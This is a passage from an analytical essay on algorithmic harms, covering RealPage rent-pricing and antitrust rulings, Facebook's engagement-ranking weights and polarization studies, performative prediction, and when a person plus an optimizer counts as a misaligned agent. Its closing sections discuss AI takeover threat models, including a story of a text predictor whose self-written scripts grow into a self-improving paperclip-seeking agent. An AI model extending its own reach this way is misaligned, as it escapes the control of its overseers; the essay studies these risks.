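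Even a shared optimizer may be legal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued did not claim on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other, and the software did not share one hotel's confidential data with another.

### Price-fixing or a structural harm

A structural account explains the rent increases by the incentives each landlord faces. A landlord who stops using the software loses revenue but barely lowers rents across the city, because the landlords of thousands of other apartments still follow its recommendations. The software has not malfunctioned. The landlord may bear tenants no ill will, and may never have asked where the recommendations came from.

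On the other account, this is ordinary price-fixing carried out through software. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for strong competition law, reads the complaint as describing an "algorithmic cartel manager" in its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026). If landlords had sent their private rent data to a consultant who phoned back each morning with a recommended price, few people would call the result structural. They would blame the consultant and any landlord who understood the arrangement.

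The single-actor test favours the second account for RealPage. The company alone could have removed the floor and stopped using competitors' private data, as the settlement now requires. Rents might still have risen for other reasons, but the software would have contributed less.

When firms use separate programs, whether the test classifies the harm as structural depends on the number of firms. With two firms, either one could restore much of the competition by setting a low fixed price, so the test doesn't classify the harm as structural. With 50 firms, one low-priced seller would make little difference. Yet in the experiments, the programs kept prices highest with two firms, the case least likely to count as structural under the test, and were less successful with three or four.

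The five-level scale of intent is harder to apply here than in the hospital case, where nobody wanted Black patients to miss out. Landlords do want higher rents, and tenants lose what landlords gain. But every seller who raises a price takes more from customers, so wanting the money can't be what makes the conduct wrong. Blame depends on whether the landlord knew that the software was replacing competition. The potential client who called it "classic price fixing" evidently understood the risk, and a landlord who signed up after reaching that conclusion would be at least reckless. The owner of one small building who turned on automatic acceptance might be negligent or wholly unaware.

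As in the UnitedHealth case, Google DeepMind's definition of misuse fits badly, because RealPage wanted landlords to use the software as they did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader definition fits better. If the allegations are true, "misuse" seems the right label for RealPage and for the landlords who understood the arrangement. "Structural" better describes the pressure on other landlords to join and the case of separate programs whose owners never meant them to cooperate.

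### Which landlords and software to count together

There are at least three ways to draw a boundary around the target-setter and the optimizer. The smallest combined system is one landlord and the software. Its goal is revenue from one building, which conflicts with the tenants' interests. But looking at this system alone doesn't explain why rents rise across a neighbourhood, and the software did not always serve the landlord well either. In June 2023 a landlord with many apartments to fill complained to RealPage that "something in your model is broken", because the recommended rents weren't falling much. RealPage explained that the model's forecast showed more revenue from leasing fewer apartments at higher prices.

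A second option is to treat RealPage and its software as one unit. This is the natural unit for a regulator, because RealPage wrote the guardrails and chose which data to pool. The federal settlement also changes how this unit operates. But RealPage collected no rent from these apartments. It earned fees from landlords who hoped to collect more rent, and it needed them to supply data and accept the recommendations.

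The third option is to treat all the participating landlords and the software as one seller. This predicts prices best, since Calder-Wang and Kim found that joint pricing fitted rents better than independent pricing. It is also the unit whose interests conflict most clearly with those of tenants as a group, who lose the option of moving to a cheaper competitor. But it is a poor guide to blame, because it groups together the executives who allegedly exchanged renewal plans and the landlords who only bought a subscription.

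## Feed-ranking systems that change the people they predict

A social media feed may change what its users want, because it selects much of what they read, whereas landlords wanted higher rents before they used RealPage's software. The company that runs the feed studies its users' behaviour to decide which posts to promote, so the feed can influence the people whose reactions it predicts and, through them, the company that sets its target.

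### How a feed ranks posts

Large platforms mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, which means reactions such as likes, comments and shares. For each post that a user could see, a model estimates the probability of each reaction. The company gives every kind of reaction a weight, and the software puts the posts with the highest weighted totals at the top:

$$\text{score}(u, x) = \sum_k w_k \, P(k \mid u, x)$$

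Here $u$ is the user, $x$ is the post, $k$ is a kind of reaction and $w_k$ is its weight. The model supplies the probabilities and people at the company choose the weights, so the ranker is a narrow optimizer.

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with and prioritise those that started conversations. The weights for each type of interaction became public in 2021, after former employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reported that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment (roughly five or more different words), message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook could multiply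 the total by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was a shared group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

Three invented posts show what these weights do. The example applies them directly to predicted reactions, which is simpler than Facebook's real formula.

| Post | Like (1 point) | Emoji (5 points) | Long comment (30 points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's new puppy | 40% | 10% | 2% | 1.50 |
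| A guide to sleeping better | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.45 |
| A friend's attack on a political party | 5% | 15% | 8% | 3.20 |

The attack ranks first, although the reader is less likely to like it than either of the others. Long comments account for 2.40 of its 3.20 points, and a long insult adds as many points as a long message of sympathy. If a stranger had written the attack, its score would fall to 0.96 and the puppy would rank first.

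### How publishers and parties adapted

In the autumn of 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about things white people are "guilty of saying" had received 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe his email and Facebook's internal research in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the ranking change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

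Political parties made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

BuzzFeed and the political parties that gave these accounts had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a party can use the algorithm to excuse a nasty campaign. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. But the 80 percent figure reflects badly on the party that volunteered it, and several parties in different countries described the same incentive.

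### Experiments on Twitter

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking selects hostile posts that users wouldn't choose for themselves. They recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

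The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with most recent |
|---|---|
| Anger that the tweet expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
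| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking. But participants in a study by Milli and colleagues said they wanted the political tweets this ranking showed them less than those a chronological feed would have shown them, so engagement was a poor proxy for what they valued.

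Ranking tweets by what people say they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference, the result was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one mostly avoided this problem, although a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might get different results.

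This study compared feeds at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. It also measured how people felt after each tweet, so it could not show whether the feelings lasted.

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter) for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension left each participant's feed unchanged for three days, then re-ranked it for seven. A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four of them.

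In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feeds of 727 people, which cut exposure by 91 percent compared with a control group. In the other, it added such posts to the feeds of 529 people and raised exposure by 23 percent. Participants rated their warmth toward the opposing party from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with about three years of change in American partisan feeling.

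The effects are small and imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Still, three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

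Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent on X. That suggests a company could demote these posts at little commercial cost, though a larger study might detect a small effect on engagement. The experiment tested how a feed can affect its readers, but it did not measure how much hostility X's own ranking adds.

### The null results from the 2020 election

Much larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues switched some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. They measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the start and found no significant change in hostility between parties. Another 2020 experiment changed how much people saw from politically like-minded sources and also found no evidence of an effect on polarization.

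One explanation is that these experiments changed the feed too broadly. A newest-first feed removes some hostile posts and some friendly ones, whereas Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts they expected to be harmful. The results are therefore compatible, but they give little support to the idea that switching off the algorithm would make people less partisan.

None of these experiments could measure how ranking changes what people choose to post. Suppose a researcher had given one Polish voter a newest-first feed in 2019. If the party's estimate was right, 80 percent of its posts would still have been negative, because the party was writing for everybody else's feed. Milli and colleagues make the same point about the 2020 studies. Measuring this effect would mean changing the ranking for a whole country, or at least for a community whose members mostly read each other's posts.

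### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if using it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. A published forecast that a bank will fail may be performative, because depositors will withdraw their money if they believe it. Weather forecasts don't affect the weather, so they aren't performative.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution. With performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use. If $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, the data come from $D(\theta)$. A company that keeps retraining its model on fresh data may reach a stable point $\theta^*$, where the model is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces:

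$$\theta^* = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{arg\,min}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z; \theta)\big]$$

Here $z$ is an observation, such as a user's reaction to a post, and $\ell$ measures the model's error on it.

Ravi, an invented reader, would comment on 2 percent of political posts if his feed took no account of his reactions. The higher the model's predicted rate, the more prominently his feed shows such posts, and the more arguments he joins. In this example, his actual rate is 2 percent plus half of the predicted rate. The model first predicts 2 percent, but Ravi comments on 3 percent. The company retrains it to predict 3 percent, and he comments on 3.5 percent. With further retraining, the two rates converge at 4 percent. An auditor who compared the predictions with his behaviour would then find no error, even though Ravi comments twice as often as he would have without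 the model.

Ravi may be commenting more only because political posts are now at the top of his feed, in which case a different ranking would soon restore his old habits. Or months of arguments may have made him more partisan, and a new ranking might not undo that. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, re-ranking changed how people felt about the other party, which supports part of the second explanation. But it didn't significantly change how much they engaged, so the experiment doesn't show a complete loop in which a feed changes people's tastes and then learns from the change.

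Critch and Russell tell a darker story, in which a program forecasts arrests and both employers and the police act on the forecasts. This raises the number of arrests in two ways. Some applicants steal to get by after employers turn them away, and closer policing catches more of the theft that would have happened anyway. Both effects make the program look accurate, although only the first increases crime.

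Performative prediction can also fall into more than one category of harm. Critch and Russell classify the story as diffusion of responsibility because one employer who stopped using the program would barely help. Facebook's feed is different, because a single company runs it and could change it at any time.

### When the feed influences its own target

Sorting harms into accident and misuse assumes that somebody outside the optimizer chose its target. This is plausible for a route planner, because people's driving does not change the firm's view of whether saving time matters. Facebook, however, based its feed-ranking weights partly on data from its users. According to Metz, the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. It also examined experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used them to predict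 how many more posts people would write as a result.

The people in Facebook's experiments had been using News Feed for years. If they had learned from earlier rankings that provocative posts get replies, and that replies are the reward for posting, the experiments would have found that comments encourage posting. Facebook would then have given comments a high weight partly because of habits its own software had created. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if it did, Facebook's managers only partly determined the target.

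A ranker need not plan to change its users. Critch and Russell note that a learning system can in principle control hidden features of its environment, such as people's state of mind, without having a model of them. The company's testing can have the same effect, because platforms try new rankings on some users and tend to keep the ones that bring people back. A ranking that does this by making people more anxious about missing something may be kept, even though no engineer wanted anxious users and the model predicted only the next click.

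Facebook could still change the weights in its ranking system, and it did so repeatedly. By September 2018 it was using a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries. In spring 2020, for civic and health posts, it reduced the influence of predicted reshares and comments further down a chain of sharing. It cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and then planned to cut it to zero from about October 2020. Staff considered how defensible the new value would be outside the company, a concern that did not come from the ranking software. According to a July 2020 proposal, they had consulted the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

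This reply is right about responsibility. Facebook's managers could have chosen other weights, so the feed's influence on the evidence doesn't excuse them. The reply is less convincing about whether they could tell which weights were better. In 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the civic and health change to other posts. According to her notes, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore judging the remedy by MSI, the measure under criticism.

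The "angry" change shows that a visible adjustment can leave the ranking unchanged. If every emoji on the political attack in the example is an angry one, giving that emoji a weight of zero lowers the post's score from 3.20 to 2.45. The post still ranks first because most of its points come from long comments.

Better evidence would have to come from people the ranking has influenced less. User surveys help, since people can dislike what they click on. But Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking also gradually affects whom people follow, so even a newest-first feed carries its influence. A company could keep a random group of users on a plain feed for years and compare their tastes with everyone else's. That would reveal slow changes in readers, though both groups would still see posts that publishers wrote for the main feed.

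### Accident, known side effect or competitive pressure

How to classify Facebook's 2018 ranking change depends on the date, as it did for the hospital score. At first, "accident" is defensible. Zuckerberg said that the change would strengthen bonds between users and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. A company spokeswoman told CNN that Facebook had run three tests on a subset of users before launch. Those tests could not have shown how publishers and political parties would behave once everyone had the new ranking. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* disputes the popular claim that Facebook weighted emojis heavily to stoke anger. It argues that the extra points went to all the new emojis, including "love", and that the consequences were unintended.

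In November 2018, a Facebook employee reported in a memo that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The employee wrote that the financial incentives from Facebook's algorithms did "not appear to be aligned with our mission". From then on, the label "known side effect" fits better, at least for those who had read the research. It fits Zuckerberg from April 2020 at the latest, if Stepanov's notes are accurate. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimization in some way and that Facebook had a team to reduce the damage. He described the problem fairly, but he also conceded that the company expected side effects.

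Competitive pressure explains why the side effect continued. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The MSI change slowed the fall in comments. The pressure was stronger for political parties, because civil parties lost readers to uncivil ones, and Spanish parties described themselves as trapped. Under the single-actor test, the harm is structural if only the parties count as actors, but not if Facebook does too, because it wrote the rules they were competing under. Facebook could also probably have changed those rules without serious harm to its business, since it had nearly three billion users and had already made the change for civic and health posts.

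US courts have been considering what Meta, Facebook's parent company, knew about harm to the mental health of children and teenagers. These cases do not decide whether the 2018 weights made politics nastier. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

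A New Mexico case dealt more directly with what Meta knew. The state argued that the company knew it was damaging children's mental health and hid what it had learned about child sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that a jury sided with the state in March and found thousands of violations, which carried a penalty of $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month. Meta disagrees with the verdict.

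Later that month Meta agreed to pay dozens of states about $17 billion and add protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The states had accused it of deliberately designing features that get children addicted. The head of Instagram had testified in defense of the platform's safety record the day before the settlement. The trial ended in its second week, so that court never ruled on whether the design was deliberate. Meta settled with another plaintiff on 30 October, during jury selection in Los Angeles, which left Snap, the company behind Snapchat, as the only defendant. Two plaintiffs would continue against Snap, according to *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026).

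"Side effect" may be the wrong term for the harm in these cases. When a feed promotes a hostile post, a company could in principle get the comments that Facebook was counting without the hostility. Compulsive use is harder to separate from the target. A teenager who can't stop scrolling at two in the morning adds to time spent and daily visits just as a contented user does, so a company that rewards its ranker for those numbers directly rewards some of the harm. Its managers may never have wanted anyone to lose sleep, but they would have needed a measure that distinguished the two users to find out whether the ranking was working.

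## When a person and an optimizer together count as the misaligned agent

A company that rewards its feed ranker for the time users spend on it has a goal and uses the ranker to reach it. Neither alone would keep a teenager scrolling at two in the morning. One could therefore call the company and the ranker a single agent that is misaligned with its users. Whether that is right depends on what counts as an agent, which people who worry about AI have argued over since at least 2012.

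That year Karnofsky, who then co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that studied the dangers of very intelligent AI. *Tools versus agents* explains that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool reports that action along with its likely effects and some alternatives, while an agent carries it out. The standard example of a tool, which appears in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is Google Maps. It shows a route, and the traveller can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

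One forum commenter doubted that this distinction mattered much. The commenter asked why anyone should prefer a person with a tool to an autonomous agent if both would reach the same bad goal equally efficiently. Another replied that a person already has a moral sense, which nobody knows how to write into software, and that people can keep each other in check if almost everybody has the tool. The first commenter accepted both points but suspected that human morality was too unreliable for very powerful tools.

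These reasons are stronger in some cases than in others. The scientists who generated 40,000 candidate poisons had qualms and stopped there. But spreading a tool widely doesn't always create a balance, since rents were higher where more buildings used pricing software.

The argument also does not specify where one system ends and the next begins. A calculator inside a machine that trades shares for profit is a tool if we draw the boundary around the calculator, but the machine as a whole is not. To decide whether a person and an optimizer form an agent, we need a test that works for any boundary.

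### Four parts that different systems can supply

One test splits agency into goals, situational awareness, planning and the capacity to act. Situational awareness means understanding the facts that bear on the goals, and planning means choosing actions that serve the goals given those facts. A person usually has all four, but people often divide them up. An executor plans and acts to carry out a dead person's wishes, and a firm may pay consultants to plan for it.

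The table applies the test to a molecule generator, first alone and then with a chemist who wants to poison somebody.

| Part | Generator alone | Generator and chemist |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | None, only a score that people gave it | The chemist's wish to kill |
| Situational awareness | Predicted properties of molecules | The same, plus what the chemist knows about suppliers and the victim |
| Planning | A search for high-scoring molecules | The chemist's plan, with the search as one step |
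| Capacity to act | None, beyond returning a list | The chemist's money, laboratory and hands |

By this test, the chemist and the generator together count as an agent, though the generator alone does not. But the chemist would also have all four parts without the generator, or with a library book in its place, so the test doesn't show that the generator is part of the agent. It also matters how much the chemist would lose without the generator. Critics of the drug company's exercise thought the loss would be very small, because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons.

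The parts also need something to connect them, which software engineers call scaffolding. It can be code or a rule for employees. With nH Predict, the alleged scaffolding was the length-of-stay target, which pressured case managers to follow the forecast.

### Testing whether the behaviour would change

A second test is based on behaviour rather than parts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

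Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

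If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is different, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The mouse must also adapt because of the consequences of its choice. Kenton and colleagues test this by removing the choice's effects. If somebody always carried the mouse to a random square whichever way it went, a mouse that knew this would have no reason to react when the cheese moved. They can use the same kind of test to find out what the mouse cares about. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop reacting to the ice, so it cares about the cheese, not the squares.

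Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the people who made it. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one.

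The same goes for the molecule generator. If someone began making weapons from the molecules at the top of its list, the generator would still return the same list. Honest chemists who found out would change the target or switch the generator off. A poisoner would be pleased, but would change the target if the molecules turned out to be harmless. The generator fails the test alone but passes when combined with either user.

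However, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system passes their test for agency depends on which variables are included. In a model that contains only molecules and their scores, the generator passes on its own, because a different scoring rule would lead its search to different molecules. The training procedure that OpenAI ran with a reversed sign would also pass, since it adjusted the language model toward whatever scored highest. The finished model would not, because its training was over. These optimizers are therefore not agents with respect to the world outside the score, where the harm happens.

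### Two programs that add up to one agent

A system can pursue an objective that none of its parts has. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, a program called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another program, the actor, takes the action with the highest prediction. Together they steer toward reward, although the actor's objective is a high prediction and the critic's is an accurate one.

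People and software can divide work in the same way. Suppose a shop's program forecasts the revenue from each possible price, and a clerk is told to charge the price with the highest forecast. Together they act like someone trying to get as much money as possible out of the customers, even though the program only has to forecast accurately and the clerk only has to follow orders.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that one could describe an actor and critic as a single agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved that this description is valid for a system that takes one action. For any change to how the parts work in the model with a separate actor and critic, a matching change to the single-agent model predicts the same behaviour. Under their general test, a group counts as a collective agent if viewing its joint behaviour as rational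 and goal-directed predicts what it does.

They also proved a limit. Suppose every part of a group follows a fixed rule that would stay the same whatever changed elsewhere in the system. Such a group can't be an agent in any non-trivial sense, provided that the simplified model is faithful and keeps all the information the group's decision depends on. ("Non-trivial" is needed because one can describe anything, even a rock, as maximising a quantity that never changes.)

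The delivery firm feeds its planner's routes straight into driverless vans. If the planner and the vans follow fixed rules, they are not an agent under this definition, even though the vans act in the world. The firm, the planner and the vans together can be an agent, because the firm's managers would change the planner's target if profits fell. Similarly, when a person uses a tool with fixed rules, the person makes the pair adaptable.

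The causal test can also treat separate agents as one. Kenton and colleagues applied it to a game in which a robot helps a human. Both have the same objective, but only the human knows the human's preferences. The test classified them as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues consider incorrect. If the test merges a user with an obedient tool, it may be only because the two share an objective.

### Whether people can supply the planning

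The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI becomes an existential threat when it has advanced capabilities, can plan toward goals, and has enough strategic awareness to recognise what it would gain from power. One response is that the AI needs only the advanced capabilities, because a person can supply the planning and strategic awareness.

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Everyone else could lose as much if the AI couldn't plan or understand the wider world, but a person who wanted power was directing it. That person would work out the steps, make the strategic judgements and hide what was going on. The Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a much smaller real example. The worm did the damage, but people had gathered the intelligence and planned the attack.

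Part of this argument was that human-directed catastrophe could come first, because software might become very capable long before it could plan for itself. That part has held up poorly, since developers have already built AI agents that plan. But people can still direct a capable tool toward a catastrophe, whether or not agents exist.

A person and a tool that have all three of Carlsmith's properties between them still differ from an autonomous AI in three ways, so the argument does more than move the agency from the AI to the pair. The pair is easier to prevent because laws and access controls already exist for people. It is also easier to detect because the person and the tool have to communicate, and harder to scale because one person can direct only a limited number of systems.

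Access controls work on outsiders. A supplier can refuse to sell dangerous DNA to a stranger, and a company can close a user's account. But these controls don't help when the dangerous user owns the tool, as Facebook owned its ranker, or when anyone can copy and modify the software. *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* is about AI designed to have no goals concerning the outside world, and its discussion concedes that openly releasing a powerful enough version would amount to giving everyone a button to end the world.

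Good evidence supports the point about detection. Much of what the public knows about NaviHealth, RealPage and Facebook comes from internal documents, which exist because people had to tell each other what to do with the software. But those documents took years to emerge, through journalists, lawsuits and a former employee, and a poisoner working alone with a generator on a private computer might not leave any.

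Scale is the weakest of the three. Human attention limits scale only if a person judges each output. At ten minutes per molecule, a chemist working eight hours a day would need 833 days to assess 40,000 candidates, but a computer could sort them by predicted toxicity in seconds. Likewise, nobody at Facebook had to approve each post. Once people have set a target and a rule for acting on the output, they can direct millions of decisions without further attention.

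So the reply doesn't defeat the objection. A pair can be an agent and still have a weak point where the person and the tool meet. It helps to treat the pair as one agent when predicting what it will do, and to examine the person and the tool separately when looking for where somebody could stop it.

### Who the pair works against

To call the pair "misaligned", we have to say whom it is misaligned with. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group, called the alignment target, which might be the designers, the users or all of humanity. If the AI gives no weight to people outside that group, it may frustrate those people's aims without limit. Members of the group can also use the AI against each other.

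Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write about future general AI that pursues goals as an autonomous agent. Their definition doesn't apply directly to a narrow optimizer, which has no goals. But it can apply to a user and an optimizer together, because the user has goals. Together, the poisoner and the generator are aligned with the poisoner but misaligned with the intended victims.

They also argue that deliberate misuse requires an AI to be somewhat aligned with its user, because people can't carry out a plan with a system that won't reliably do what they want. For a narrow optimizer, the equivalent is accuracy on the chosen target. A toxicity predictor that is usually wrong is of little use to either a poisoner or a chemist who wants safe drugs. Making the predictor more accurate therefore helps the person and the tool together do what the person wants, whatever that is, and may make them more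 dangerous to everyone else.

They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. An AI is statically aligned if its goals match the target group's now, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching when the group changes its mind. Dynamic alignment allows more sophisticated misuse, because the user can revise a plan and the AI will still follow it. A molecule generator can't adjust by itself when its user changes plans, but the user can give it a new scoring function in minutes. The pair is therefore as flexible as a dynamically aligned AI, even though the generator has no model of the user's goals.

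These ideas suggest treating a person and an optimizer as one misaligned agent if the pair would look for another way to harm somebody's interests when the first way failed, and if the person would be much less able to do this without the optimizer. A poisoner whose supplier refused to make one molecule could rerun the molecule generator to find another, so that pair meets the first condition. It meets the second only if the molecule generator makes poisoning easier. The user and GPT-N in the fusion scenario produced a design that worked against the public, but they fail the first condition because they would not have tried again if the plans for the fusion generator had turned out to be useless for bombs.

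The rule assumes that the user understands the output, sets the target without help, has wishes that the tool didn't create, and does the planning. It works poorly when any of these assumptions is false.

### When the user cannot judge the output

A person working with an optimizer supplies the pair's goals by accepting some outputs and rejecting others. *Tools versus agents* describes a user asking an AI how to prevent human suffering. The AI returns one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases. The user can be trusted to choose correctly, but the choice is easy only because both plans come with a plain description of their effects.

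If the plan is complicated, a person or a program has to write that description. One commenter in the 2012 debate pointed out that explaining a very advanced plan so that people could understand it would take a great deal of intelligence. The user would then have to trust the software's summary as well as its plan, and a second summary explaining how it wrote the first would raise the same problem.

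A person and an optimizer together adapt only to effects that one of them can notice. If the fusion generator had produced no electricity, its user would have gone back to GPT-N for a better design. But the user would have published the same plans even if a hidden flaw had made the generator easier to weaponise. By the causal test, the pair was therefore an agent with respect to electricity but not with respect to bombs. Saying that a pair is an agent is incomplete without saying which outcome it responds to.

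### When many people set the target

Thousands of people may also set an optimizer's targets without ever agreeing on anything. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* presents stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction, although no single person, organisation or machine is the cause. In these stories, no particular person can be paired with the optimizer.

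Whether a crowd behaves like one agent depends on how it combines its members' choices. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution their country would allow. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared the errors with those from assuming that pollution levels would stay the same.

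| Voting rule | Error, each country as one agent | Error, assuming no change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (voters pay for the cost their votes impose on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The simulation is a proof of concept with deliberately simple assumptions. In it, a consistent way of combining votes was enough to make a country behave as if it had a goal, whether or not its citizens shared one. Under the random rule, one person with definite preferences made each decision, but the country was too erratic to treat as an agent.

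Shared pricing software may combine landlords' choices in a similar way. A landlord can therefore unknowingly be part of a collective that acts against tenants, and the collective's apparent goal may be one that nobody intended.

### When the tool shapes its user

A feed can change what its users want, so a user's goals may partly be a product of the feed. One proposed safeguard is to have a recommendation system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of actual clicks. The system would then seem to have no incentive to change the user's opinions.

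Kenton and colleagues found a gap in this proposal. Companies commonly build the model from past clicks, which already reflect how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people's opinions had shifted differently, the predicted clicks would have been different, and so would the recommendations. By the causal test, the system may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way even though nobody asked it to. The proposal would be safer if the predictions didn't depend on how recommendations change people.

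This also makes dynamic alignment less reassuring than it sounds, because a system can keep matching its users' wishes either by following those wishes or by shifting them toward what it already provides. A survey that found users satisfied would not distinguish the two. To tell them apart, researchers would have to know what users would have wanted without the system, and there may be no good answer for people who have used a feed since childhood.

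### When planning moves into the software

A planning tool could also recommend using itself. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking an AI for the best plan that stays within its controller's resources, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is one of those resources, and possibly the most effective, so the best plan may well give it a larger role.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) turns this idea into a story. The AI is a text predictor that seems as safe as an AI could be. It has no wants or memory, and can do the equivalent of only about ten seconds of human thought at a time. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short script. The script prompts the text predictor for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry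 out each one, and runs whatever code it returns.

The user reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had. The script might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders and sent thousands of emails. Or one of the generated programs might have added a way to track the remaining time, and another might have rewritten the original script to use that information. Later programs might have added error handling, a database of results and access to more computers. The text predictor would have stayed the same while the programs around it grew into a self-improving system aimed at getting paperclips.

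Veedrac argues that an agent could be built without anyone, including the AI, wanting one. A system that is extremely good at general tasks will find effective methods, and building an agent is an effective method for many tasks. Forbidding the text predictor to call itself might not help, because the next best answer could be to call a different text predictor.

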